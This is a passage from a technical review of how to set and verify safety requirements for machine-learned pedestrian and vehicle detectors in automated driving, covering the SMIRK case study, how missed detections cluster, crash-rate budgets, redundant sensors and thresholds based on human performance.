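The second learned model, an autoencoder, checks for unfamiliar input. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into far fewer numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. The rebuilt image is close to the original when the original resembles the training data, so a large difference suggests an unfamiliar object. SMIRK rejects the object when the average squared difference exceeds 0.004.

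At first the team gave the autoencoder the whole image, but an unfamiliar shape changed too little of the image to stand out. The final version uses only the area inside the detector's box, stretched to the average proportions of a pedestrian. It also ignores objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably tell cylinders from people. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it rejects that object in all later frames, so one mistaken rejection can prevent braking for the rest of the encounter.

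### Which requirements SMIRK met

The verification team measured the component with and without the check:

| Requirement | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m: at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m: at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m: at most 0.1% | 0.21%, not met | 0.015% |
| Sequences with no more than one miss: at least 99% | 99.87% | 97.7%, not met |

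The component easily met the other two requirements. Its largest position error was 12.8 cm, and its slowest image took 52 milliseconds. But neither version meets all the requirements as written. The detector alone raises too many false alarms, and adding the check causes repeated misses in too many sequences. Borg and colleagues report the sequence requirement as met because they tested it against a limit of 3% of sequences, but the requirement allows only 1%.

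The accuracy figures also show that a numerical requirement can be ambiguous. The team divided correct detections by all images, including those without a pedestrian, so a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. With the check, the component scored 94.4% but found 98% of the pedestrians. This mistake made the component look worse than it was, but a different denominator could hide a failure.

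The check caused 2,762 additional misses, and the published counts imply that all of them occurred within 50 metres, where a miss is most dangerous. Of these, 2,546 involved the construction worker, who looked different from the people in the training data. If the three test figures appear about equally often at that range, as they do overall, the component missed the worker in about 9% of images. That exceeds the 7% limit, although the average for all three figures is well within it.

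Children account for more misses overall, and Borg and colleagues single them out as the most troublesome group, but nearly all of those misses occur beyond 80 metres. Within 50 metres, the component missed the child in less than 1% of images. A separate limit for each kind of pedestrian would have exposed the problem with the worker. The requirement to find pedestrians regardless of appearance was meant to cover such cases, but it set no number, so it could not be used to decide whether the component passed.

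The team then tested the complete system in 25 scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and direction so that every pair of values occurs together at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25, including the four with the construction worker, as soon as the radar indicated less than four seconds to a collision. These tests therefore did not reveal the problem in the image data. In 13 further scenarios with simple shapes, SMIRK never braked.

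The car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, it was travelling at 16 m/s when a pedestrian 20 metres ahead ran towards it, and braking barely reduced its speed. In the other, it slowed from 11 m/s to about 3 m/s before the collision. Both runs satisfy SMIRK's system requirement to start braking when a collision is imminent. They would fail a rule requiring the car to avoid contact, even if no car could have stopped in time.

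The absence of ghost braking is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulated scenes contain only what a script adds. The tests therefore cover a few simple shapes and no dogs, dustbins or shadows. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator limits the value of such examples and leave open how to specify them. The confidence threshold they chose on the development images also produced false alarms at twice the intended rate on the verification images.

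### Revising the requirements after failures

AMLAS works mainly from the system down to the component, although its steps can be repeated when tests reveal a problem. Bennaceur and colleagues focus on such problems in their method, REAL. They begin with a goal model, a diagram that divides a goal into smaller ones until a single component is responsible for each. For example, the goal that pedestrians cross safely requires the learned component to detect them and the brake controller to stop the car. It also depends on an assumption about the world, that the crossing is visible.

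An evolutionary algorithm then searches for scenarios in which the goal fails. It generates scenarios from a grammar, a set of rules that engineers write for combining people, environments and behaviour into valid scenarios. It runs them in the driving simulator CARLA and favours those that lead to collisions, late braking or unnecessary braking. Engineers discard failures in scenarios that are unrealistic or outside the intended domain. The search can only find failures in scenarios the grammar can generate, so it will miss any problem with dogs if the grammar doesn't include them.

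Engineers group the remaining failures into obstacles, which are conditions that prevent a goal from holding. In the braking example, Bennaceur and colleagues found three: pedestrians who appear too small, clothing or backgrounds that make people hard to distinguish, and poor visibility. An obstacle is more useful than a list of failed runs because it identifies the requirement or assumption that needs to change. For example, engineers can restate "The detector missed this child" as "The detection requirement doesn't hold for small pedestrians".

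They then tried repairs to the model, the training data, the system and the requirements:

| Repair | Measured result |
|---|---|
| Use a larger detector | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but late braking at short distances remained |
| Train further on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
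| Train further on 50 examples of failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures with children and fog remained |
| Brake gently from 30% confidence and fully above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8%, or 2 of 25 runs |
| State limits for visibility, delay and confidence | No separate measurement |

These results support the general approach of connecting each failure to a specific repair, but support some of the explanations less well. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the late braking with the larger detector to its longer processing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds per image. A car at 70 km/h travels only about 3 cm in the extra time, so the delay can't explain a collision unless it disrupted some other part of the software.

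Some of the improvement from further training may come from the detector learning what people look like in CARLA, the simulator in which the team tested it. The original detector had learned from ordinary photographs, and the additional examples came from CARLA. The original fog experiment also had only five runs for each type of pedestrian, and a system that fails one time in five would pass all five about a third of the time.

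Bennaceur and colleagues conclude that restoring the requirement takes coordinated changes at several levels. But in the scenarios they report, further training alone eliminated the collisions, while changing the braking logic left 8%. The argument for changing the braking logic is that it may also help with failures nobody has trained for. It probably also causes more unnecessary braking, since the car now reacts to detections at 30% confidence, but they don't report how much. No real users or engineers took part in the study, so it doesn't show how people would decide which failures to accept.

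### Whether the component numbers achieve the system target

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) object in *The missing link* that safety arguments for learned components usually lack the step that connects the component's performance to the safety of the car. They cite a template whose sample claim about the system is a limit of 89 crashes per million miles, and whose sample claim about the component is that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not show how the 87% affects the crash rate. They find Gauerhof and colleagues' example compelling, but say it offers no general method for connecting system claims to component claims.

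In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues explicitly assume that the requirements allocated to the component are correct, and leave their justification to the safety case for the whole system. This division of work is reasonable provided that the system safety case does justify them. They also ask for evidence that the detailed component requirements preserve the intent of the allocated ones, but expert review can provide this without any calculation.

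The objection matters for SMIRK because a detector that leads the car to hit people could meet its requirements while a safer one fails them. A detector that never recognises one pedestrian in a hundred, perhaps because of unusual clothing, but always recognises everyone else could meet all four limits on detection errors, because only about 1% of its five-frame sequences would contain two or more misses. A detector that misses pedestrians in 6% of frames at random, regardless of who is in them, would fail the sequence requirement, because about 3% of its sequences would contain two or more misses. Yet it would find practically everyone in time to brake, because a four-second approach gives it around forty frames.

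Nobody can say whether failing to brake for one pedestrian in a hundred is acceptable for SMIRK either, because its system requirement doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. Other safeguards, including the driver, might prevent some of those collisions, but the requirements on the detector aren't based on any estimate of how often they would.

Salay and colleagues propose stating the claims about the car and the detector as limits on probabilities, so that engineers can calculate one from the other. For this, they need to know which patterns of misses cause a crash and how often the car meets situations where those patterns are dangerous.

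## How many missed detections can the system tolerate?

A braking system can tolerate a detector that misses a pedestrian in many separate frames, but not one that keeps missing the same pedestrian until the car must brake. The acceptable number of misses therefore depends on how they cluster. Engineers can work backwards from a permitted collision rate to a permitted miss rate, but their assumptions about clustering can change the answer by a factor of thousands.

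### Eighteen chances to detect one pedestrian

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) towards a pedestrian standing in its lane, who first becomes visible at 40 metres. The brakes slow the car at 7 m/s², the camera delivers ten frames a second, there is no delay, and one detection is enough to make the car brake. Stopping takes v²/2a = 13.8 metres, so the car has to start braking within the first 26.2 metres. It covers 1.39 metres per frame, which leaves 18 full frames. The car hits the pedestrian only if the detector misses the pedestrian in all 18.

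Suppose the detector misses pedestrians in 10% of frames. If misses are independent, meaning that a miss in one frame doesn't change the chance of a miss in the next, the chance of missing a pedestrian in all 18 frames is 0.1¹⁸, or 10⁻¹⁸. If they are fully dependent, the detector finds a given pedestrian either in every frame or in none, and the chance is 10⁻¹. Both detectors have the same 10% miss rate, so a test that measures only that rate can't distinguish them.

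Engineers derive a permitted miss rate by dividing the permitted collisions per kilometre by the encounters per kilometre. If a car meets a pedestrian in its lane once every 1,000 km and the safety target is at most one collision in 10 million km, then at most one encounter in 10,000 may end in a collision. The detector could miss pedestrians in about 60% of frames if misses were independent, because the chance of missing all 18 frames would be 0.6¹⁸, or about 10⁻⁴, but in only 0.01% of frames if misses were fully dependent.

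The number of frames is also sensitive to the other assumptions. This table changes one at a time and keeps the independent 10% miss rate:

| Change to the example | Full frames available | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Braking starts half a second after detection | 13 | 10⁻¹³ |
| A slippery road halves the deceleration | 8 | 10⁻⁸ |
| The pedestrian first becomes visible at 20 metres | 4 | 10⁻⁴ |
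| Braking requires detections in three consecutive frames | 18 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |

Designers often add a rule like the one in the last row to suppress false alarms. In this example, the rule raises the chance of a collision far more than the slippery road does, even though the number of frames stays at 18.

Some published safety metrics assume that frames are independent. For robot arms that work beside people, Zhang, Chong and Youcef-Toumi (2023), in *How Does Perception Affect Safety*, calculate the chance of a collision as (1 − recall)^m, where m is the number of frames the detector can process before the arm gets too close. They state the independence assumption explicitly. Under this formula, a detector scores better if it runs faster. Doubling the frame rate in the braking example would leave 37 frames and reduce the calculated chance from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻³⁷. But an image taken a twentieth of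 a second after the last one shows almost the same scene, so the extra frames add little protection.

### Why misses come in runs

Consecutive frames show the same person in the same clothes against much the same background. If the detector misses someone because a dark coat blends into a dark hedge, it will probably miss them again a tenth of a second later. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that detection depends mainly on persistent features of the object and its surroundings. In one of their examples, a detector lost a car for three frames after detecting it steadily for some time, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed the lidar's laser pulses.

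They use this case to show how a false assumption of independence affects a tracker. If the tracker estimates a 99.9% probability that the car exists, and treats misses as independent with a 5% chance in each frame, three misses in a row lower its estimate to 11%, because such a run would be very unlikely for a real car. If the tracker instead allows for misses that persist, its estimate falls only to 87.5%, and it can connect the next detection to the same car. This correction helps only with objects that the detector has already found, so it doesn't help with a pedestrian whom the detector misses from the start.

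A simple model shows how much persistence matters in the braking example. Keep the overall miss rate at 10% of frames, but give every miss a fixed chance of being followed by another. As that chance rises, the detector misses in fewer but longer runs:

| Average length of a run of misses | Chance of missing in all 18 frames |
|---|---|
| 1.1 frames (independent misses) | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 2 frames | 1 in 1.3 million |
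| 5 frames | 1 in 440 |
| 10 frames | 1 in 60 |
| Never ends | 1 in 10 |

Runs of missed detections that average only half a second are enough to break the limit of one in 10,000. The length of the gaps in detection also mattered in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which simulated a car following another vehicle. Gap length affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

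Whether a gap in detection counts as short depends on the situation and on the rest of the software. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports simulations of highway driving in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, or about four frames at the rate used here. Collisions followed in 27.3% of runs. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object, much as Uber's software did in Tempe whenever it reclassified the pedestrian. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, so a gap can affect braking even after detection resumes.

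Engineers need to agree on how to count misses before they can set a limit on them. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) lists the choices that testers have to make. One is whether a single missed frame in an otherwise complete track counts as a miss, since testers might exclude it if they show that it is irrelevant to driving. Another is how to treat computing time. If testers compare each result with the scene when the camera took the image, rather than when the result became available, their scores don't include the delay. In the braking example, the system loses one frame for every tenth of a second of delay.

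A requirement on whole approaches fits the example best: "The detector may miss a pedestrian in every frame between 40 metres and the braking point on at most one approach in 10,000." This allows for any kind of clustering among misses, but testing it takes many recorded approaches, which are harder to collect than single images.

### A bound that needs no independence

Engineers who can't measure the dependence between misses can assume the worst. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, do this for a car that drives at constant speed along a straight road where stationary objects occasionally block the lane. In each frame, the perception system estimates the distance to the nearest object. The car brakes as soon as an estimate falls below a threshold c, which is longer than the braking distance. The system therefore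 makes several estimates, say k of them, while the car crosses the buffer between the two distances. The car hits the object only if every estimate D₁ to D_k is too long:

P(collision) ≤ P(D₁ > c and … and D_k > c) ≤ the smallest of P(D₁ > c), …, P(D_k > c)

The last step holds because whenever all the estimates fail, the most reliable one has failed too. So the chance that all of them fail can't be greater than the chance that the most reliable one fails, however strongly the failures are connected. An object that the system doesn't detect counts as infinitely far away.

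In their example, the target is fewer than one collision in 100,000 km. Suppose road statistics show fewer than 0.01 objects per kilometre, and tests show that the estimate in the chosen frame has a less than 0.001 chance of being too long. The car then has fewer than 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ collisions per kilometre, which meets the target.

Both inputs come from samples, so either could be wrong. If engineers have confidence 1 − α₁ in the first and 1 − α₂ in the second, they can have confidence of at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂) in the conclusion, because the chance that at least one input is wrong can't exceed the sum of the two chances. Two claims at 95% confidence therefore support a conclusion at 90%. If the claims come from independent data sets, the confidence rises slightly to (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂), which is 90.25% in this example.

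In the pedestrian example, engineers could therefore set a requirement on one frame instead of 18. The obvious choice is the last frame before the car must brake, when the pedestrian is nearest and looks largest. Exactly one frame falls between 13.8 and 15.2 metres, so the requirement could read, "Between 13.8 and 15.2 metres, the detector misses at most 0.01% of pedestrians." A detector that meets this requirement stays within the limit of one collision in 10,000 encounters, even if it misses far more pedestrians further away. Testers can also check the requirement with single images.

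But engineers have to choose the distance before looking at the results. Vaicenavicius and colleagues warn that estimating the failure rate at each distance separately and taking the lowest isn't generally enough, because each estimate adds its own uncertainty. If engineers don't know in advance which distance is best, they can use the average failure rate over several distances, because the lowest rate is never above the average.

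The same approach can show that a system is unsafe. Here Vaicenavicius and colleagues make the optimistic assumption that errors are independent, although they expect that overestimating a distance in one frame makes overestimating it in the next more likely. If the car would hit too many objects even with independent errors, no realistic dependence between errors would make it safe. Neither test settles whether the detector that misses pedestrians in 10% of frames is safe, because the optimistic calculation gives 10⁻¹⁸ and the pessimistic one gives 10⁻¹. Engineers would need either a lower miss rate at close range or evidence about how long misses last.

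Vaicenavicius and colleagues present their example as a teaching exercise. They acknowledge that unnecessary braking can cause rear-end collisions, but the example treats it as harmless, so a system that braked all the time would meet their target.

### Patterns of misses that cause a crash

Salay and colleagues extend this kind of calculation to a car with a tracker. Their safety-case template, ISCaP, divides the crashes that perception errors can cause into hazardous misperception patterns. Each one combines a driving scenario with the sequences of errors that would lead to a crash in it. Engineers then factor the probability of a crash:

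P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(pattern, given the scenario) × P(crash, given the scenario and the pattern)

The scenario rate comes from traffic data, and engineers can estimate the crash rate by simulating drives with deliberately inserted errors. Only the pattern rate normally depends on the detector, so a team that retrains its detector can keep most of the argument and recalculate one term. The total risk is the sum over all the patterns, plus an allowance for crashes in scenarios that nobody listed. Salay and colleagues point to an NHTSA list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6% uncovered. They note that this works only if automated cars crash in the same kinds of situations as human drivers.

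In the worked example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h. Its lidar detector, PointPillars, processes ten frames a second. In normal operation, the car brakes gently and stops four metres short of the vehicle. If the detector misses the vehicle, the tracker keeps tracking it but drops it after nine consecutive misses. The car then stops braking and may even speed up, because the road ahead appears empty.

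Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to find the worst moment for this to happen, which is when the car is 19.65 metres from the stopped vehicle and has slowed to about 29 km/h. If it accelerates for 0.48 seconds from that point, even its strongest braking can't prevent a crash. Those 0.48 seconds span five frames, so the detector must miss the vehicle at least 9 + 5 = 14 times to cause a crash.

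They define the pattern more broadly, as at least 14 misses anywhere in an approach of up to 55 frames. This includes harmless cases, such as two separate groups of nine misses, but it simplifies the calculation without understating the risk. For the same reason, they assume that every approach with this pattern ends in a crash. They then measured how often the detector missed the vehicle directly ahead, with separate figures for crowded scenes, meaning those with more than ten objects within 40 metres:

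| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper limit on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two crash probabilities by each scene type's share gives 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one crash in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes contribute nearly nine-tenths of this, although the detector's measured miss rate was lower in them. Only 67 test frames showed crowded scenes, so the upper limit on their miss rate is high. Their large contribution is therefore not evidence that the detector performs worse in them. Collecting more crowded scenes would be the most effective next step.

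Salay and colleagues assume one such approach every 500 metres. The car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so the scenario rate is 0.0022 per frame, and the final bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame. The detector processes 36,000 frames an hour, so the bound allows a crash about every 126 hours, or every 5,000 km. The actual rate could be far lower, since several steps overstate the risk, but this result would not justify putting the car on the road.

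However, the calculation treats misses as independent, which can make its upper bound too low. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual vehicles, which the detector may miss in every frame. If it never recognises one stopped vehicle in a thousand, the chance of a crash per approach is at least 10⁻³, ten times the supposed upper bound. At a miss rate of 6.7%, an approach of 55 frames contains 3.7 misses on average. The average would be higher if more than about 26% of approaches contained 14 or more misses. Without assuming independence, the measurements therefore show only that the chance of a crash per approach in ordinary scenes is at most about 26%.

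The template can handle dependent errors because engineers may use a different formula for each condition. For example, Salay and colleagues suggest treating errors caused by rain or snow as independent but errors caused by another car's reflective surface as persistent. Someone still has to find out which vehicles and conditions produce persistent errors.

ISCaP also changes what engineers measure. Recall and average precision count every object, whereas Salay and colleagues count only errors that belong to a hazardous pattern. For the stopped vehicle, the metric is the share of frames in which the detector misses the vehicle directly ahead; misses in other lanes don't count. The equivalent for pedestrian braking would be the miss rate for people in or entering the car's path, measured from the point where they become visible to the point where the car must brake.

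The number 14 applies to one particular car. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the same nine and five misses for a different type of detector, which draws boxes on images. But the nine comes from the tracker's settings and the five from the car's speed, brakes and acceleration, so engineers would have to repeat the analysis for any other vehicle. Giving the tracker a longer memory would raise the number, but the car would then keep braking for people who had already left the road.

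### From perception errors per hour to collisions per hour

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) offers a simpler calculation based on the mean time between failures (MTBF), where a failure is a collision. It multiplies the rate of severe perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error would cause a collision. A severe error is one that changes the car's decision about emergency braking and could lead to serious injury or death.

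For the second factor, they used drone recordings of traffic on German highways. They counted a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the car was closing in on it with less than five seconds to a collision:

| Speed (km/h) | Share of driving | Share of that driving in dangerous situations | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| 100–130 | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
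| 130–180 | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |

The products add up to 19.9% of driving time. If errors are equally likely in safe and dangerous situations, about one severe error in five would become a collision. Rain can break this assumption by making objects harder to detect and the road more slippery at the same time.

Oboril and colleagues estimate that human drivers on German highways have an accident with severe or fatal injuries about once every 130,000 hours. To meet a rounded target of one such accident per 100,000 hours, the perception system may make at most 10⁻⁵ / 0.199 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ severe errors per hour, or one in 20,000 hours. Their text gives the limit as 10⁻⁴ without a unit, which makes sense only as a rounded figure per hour. If it were read as a rate per frame, at ten frames a second, it would allow 3.6 severe errors an hour, about 70,000 times too many. The correct limit per frame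 is roughly 1.4 in a billion.

This limit is far stricter than the 60% derived earlier for independent misses. The targets and roads differ, but the gap arises mainly because Oboril and colleagues assume that one severe error in a dangerous situation is enough to cause a collision, whereas the car in the pedestrian example crashes only after 18 misses in a row. The 60% limit also applies only to frames with a pedestrian in the lane, while the stricter limit covers all driving.

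To show the calculation in the other direction, Oboril and colleagues tested PointPillars on 1.4 hours of recordings from another data set. It made three severe errors, lasting 17 frames in total. Counting each frame as an error gives 12.1 errors an hour (the paper has "per second" by mistake) and a collision every 0.4 hours. Counting each severe error once would give a collision about every 2.3 hours. Either collision rate is far too high for a real car, but the detector is an academic one that finds only about 90% of objects, and the researchers assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still.

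The model's main weakness is that it counts missed frames rather than separate events. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that it treats one miss lasting 500 frames the same as 100 misses lasting five frames each. In the pedestrian example, the long miss could easily cover a whole approach and cause a collision, while a five-frame miss would leave 13 other chances to brake. They plan to add the duration of errors to the model.

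Perception failures can't account for the whole permitted collision rate either, because cars also crash for other reasons. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, suggest reserving between a tenth and a half of the acceptable risk for perception, and say the choice needs more research and public debate. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) finds that when perception failures are rare, most of the risk comes from failures of the driving policy, the software that decides how the car moves.

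That finding depends heavily on the chosen inputs. In some of the experiments, the policy fails at a rate of 0.001 when perception has failed and 10⁻⁶ when it has worked. If perception fails one time in 10,000, its failures add only about 10⁻⁷ to a total risk of roughly 10⁻⁶. But a rate of 0.001 means the car copes with nearly every perception failure, which would not be true of a car that relies on one detector to find a pedestrian.

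### Searching for every acceptable detector

Formulas become unwieldy when detection depends on distance and the controller reacts to uncertain estimates. In *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023) instead simulate the whole system with many hypothetical detectors and record which ones keep it safe. This gives engineers a set of acceptable performance levels, from which they can choose the easiest to achieve.

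The main application Katz and colleagues consider is an aircraft that uses cameras to avoid other aircraft. They describe its perception system with three numbers. Two define how the probability of detection falls linearly with distance, and the third is the horizontal field of view. A detector with a long range might be safe with a narrower view than another detector needs. Katz and colleagues call a combination of the three numbers safe if fewer than 30% of simulated encounters end in a near mid-air collision, and they require at least 95% confidence before accepting it.

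The direct method is to test every combination on a grid. With 21 values for each of the line's two parameters and eight for the field of view, there are 3,528 combinations. Katz and colleagues simulated 10,000 encounters for each, about 35 million in all, to obtain reference results. Their faster method, called smoothing bandits, runs one encounter at a time and uses the results so far to decide which combination to try next. It favours combinations that seem likely to be safe or that it has rarely tried.

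The method also shares results between similar detectors. Ten safe encounters with one detector count as somewhat fewer than ten for a slightly different one, since the two should be about equally safe. This greatly reduces the simulation needed but could wrongly extend the safe set across a sharp boundary, so the method learns from the data how far to share results in each region. On a simpler test problem, balancing a pendulum from camera images, a version with a fixed amount of sharing found most of the safe set after 500 simulations, compared with 4.4 million for the full grid. After 2,000, it had wrongly accepted two combinations, which was still within the permitted error rate.

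A 30% failure threshold is suitable for demonstrating a method, but not for certifying an aircraft. At a threshold of one in a million, each combination would need millions of simulated encounters, unless the simulation concentrated on rare failures. The detector's description also has no parameter for how long misses last. Katz and colleagues partly address this by choosing lines at or below the measured detection rates of two real networks. In 200 simulated encounters, these simplified detectors led to more near-collisions than the networks. That suggests the simplification was cautious in this simulator, though 200 encounters are too few to rule out rare, persistent failures.

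For pedestrian braking, engineers could add the average number of consecutive frames missed as another parameter. The search would then produce requirements such as "a miss rate of up to 10% if runs of misses average two frames, or up to 1% if they average five", which testers could check on recordings of vehicles approaching pedestrians.

### What redundant sensors do to the budget

As in the earlier radar and camera example, when two sensors fail independently and either can trigger braking, each can be much less reliable than the whole system has to be. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) sets a target of 10⁷ hours of driving between dangerous sensing failures. It divides the sensors into a camera subsystem and a radar and lidar subsystem, each of which needs to achieve only 10⁴ hours. If each subsystem fails in one hour out of 10⁴, independently of the other, both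 fail in the same hour once in 10⁸ hours, which is ten times the target.

Even a small share of failures with a common cause is enough to undo this. Suppose 1% of the camera subsystem's failures have a cause, such as dense fog, that also disables the other subsystem. The two then fail together about once every 10⁶ hours, ten times as often as the target allows. Making each subsystem's other failures rarer would hardly help, because the common cause accounts for almost all the joint failures.

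Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether neural networks fail independently when they do the same job. They trained image classifiers on small academic data sets and varied the training data, the network design and the starting weights. Even between the most different networks, errors had a correlation of about 0.6, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the networks fail on exactly the same images. For two detectors with the same miss rate p and correlation ρ, the chance that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p). If each misses 1% of pedestrians, both would miss 0.01% if their errors were independent, but about 0.6% if the correlation were 0.6. With that correlation, the second detector would catch only about 40% of the pedestrians the first one misses, instead of 99%.

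They also tried training networks to make different errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, though not enough to get the full benefit of independence. These were toy experiments with handwritten characters and small pictures, so the figure of 0.6 may not apply to pedestrian detectors. But they do show that engineers can't assume two networks are independent just because they were trained separately.

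Independence is more plausible for physically different sensors. Vaicenavicius and colleagues note that lighting determines what a camera records but shouldn't affect a lidar signal. They expect the remaining errors of the two sensors to be almost unrelated once the atmospheric conditions and the layout of the scene are fixed. But atmospheric conditions vary, which is enough to make the failures correlated. Suppose that 2% of encounters happen in fog, where camera and lidar each miss 30% of pedestrians, and that each misses 0.1% otherwise. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both sensors miss the same person in 0.18% of encounters. Multiplying their overall miss rates of 0.7% each gives 0.005%, which is too low by a factor of nearly 40.

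*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) therefore recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors. A second ordinary camera adds little protection against darkness, for example, but a thermal camera might add a lot. Coverage can also depend on direction. If only the front-facing sensors overlap, a child running in from the side may be visible to only one sensor.

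A budget for redundant sensors thus needs a limit on how often both miss the same pedestrian, and engineers have to measure this joint rate on simultaneous recordings from both sensors. Without that measurement, the worst-case rule for frames applies to sensors too, so engineers can assume only that the pair misses no more people than the better sensor does alone.

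## Can human performance set the requirement?

Human performance can set part of the requirement. Engineers can use it to decide how far an image may deteriorate before a component is allowed to do worse, but not how well the component has to perform to begin with. Hu and colleagues base their requirements on the rule that if a change in an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the component's either. Engineers can therefore apply the rule without defining what a pedestrian is.

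*Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) presented an early version of the idea for street scenes. It separated outputs that must stay the same when the image changes from outputs that must change with it. If a pedestrian appears further to the right, the detector's box must move by the same distance but keep its size and label. If the image only gains a little noise, the output must not change.

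One test of this requirement used YOLOv4, a widely used object detector, and added image noise that a visibility formula rated as invisible to people. The detector then mistook a sign for a traffic light, but it also found a car it had missed in the original image. Both changes violate the requirement, although finding the car is an improvement. Later versions of the requirement compare average performance over many images instead.

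### Measuring how much an image has changed

Software for adding frost or noise to an image has adjustable settings, but the same setting can affect two images very differently. Brightening a dark photograph makes objects easier to see, whereas brightening an already bright one can wash them out. Hu and colleagues therefore state their requirements in terms of the visible effect on the image, which they call visual change and write here as Δ:

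Δ = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image

Δ = 1 − VIF otherwise

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing formula that estimates how much of an image's visual information survives a change. It equals 1 when the changed image's quality is as good as the original's and approaches 0 as the information disappears. A second formula determines whether people could see the change. In examples by Hu and colleagues, a change of 0.005 is minimal, 0.71 is still reasonable, and 0.96 leaves an object that people can't recognise.

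A program calculates Δ from the two images, so nobody has to rate each test image by eye. But VIF works only for changes that weaken the signal or add noise locally, such as blur and shifts in brightness or contrast. It can't measure the effect of rotating a pedestrian.

Hu and colleagues chose which changes to study using CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 ways conditions can disturb computer vision. The checklist covers the light source, the medium the light passes through, the object, the observer (here the camera) and the algorithm. Each entry combines a property of one of these with a guide word that describes how the property could go wrong. Defocus blur, for example, corresponds to an entry about the camera's focus.

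They removed entries that a change to a single image can't represent, such as those involving time or several cameras, which left 954. Of 50 image-changing functions in two software libraries, 45 matched at least one of these entries, and 31 of those could produce a continuous range of effects. Taking one function per entry reduced the list to eight. The experiment therefore covers only a small part of the checklist. Removing the entries that involve time also excludes persistent effects, such as dirt that stays on the lens for a whole approach.

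### Two preservation requirements

Correctness-preservation means that the component performs at least as well on changed images as on the originals, provided that people would tolerate the change:

m(changed images with Δ ≤ t_c) ≥ m(original images)

Here m is a performance measure that compares the component's output with the true labels, such as accuracy for a classifier or average precision for a detector. The threshold t_c is the largest visual change at which people maintain their accuracy.

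Prediction-preservation concerns whether the component gives the same answer before and after the change, whether or not that answer is right. Let s be the average agreement between the two answers, which for a classifier is simply the share of images on which they match. The requirement is:

s(changed images with Δ ≤ t_p) ≥ s(changed images with Δ ≤ ε)

The threshold t_p is the visual change up to which people keep giving the same answers. The right-hand side measures agreement on images that have hardly changed. Without this baseline, the component would have to give the same answer before and after the change for every image, which might be impossible. In their experiments with people, Hu and colleagues set ε so that the least-changed 5% of images served as the comparison.

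Checking prediction-preservation doesn't require correct labels, so a team can use unlabelled driving footage. But as Hu and colleagues point out, a component can meet this requirement by making the same mistakes before and after the change. A component that meets only correctness-preservation may recognise different objects before and after the change, as long as it gets equally many right.

Hu and colleagues illustrate both requirements with an example in which the classifier ResNet50 labels three photographs and six versions of them with altered brightness. It labels one of the three originals and two of the six altered versions correctly. Its accuracy is 33% on both sets, so it meets correctness-preservation. It gives all three of the least-altered versions the same label as the original, but only five of the six versions overall, so it fails prediction-preservation.

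### What people could still recognise

To find the thresholds, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose between "car" and "not car". A pattern of visual noise followed each image to limit further processing in the brain. Nobody saw more than one version of the same photograph, and the researchers discarded results from people who failed qualification tests or sanity checks.

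For each of the eight changes, the researchers prepared 1,000 pairs of original and changed images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Five people judged each image, which produced 80,000 answers in total. The researchers then sorted the pairs by visual change, smoothed the results and looked for the level at which people's performance fell significantly below its starting value. They repeated the experiment for four of the changes on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller and blurrier pictures:

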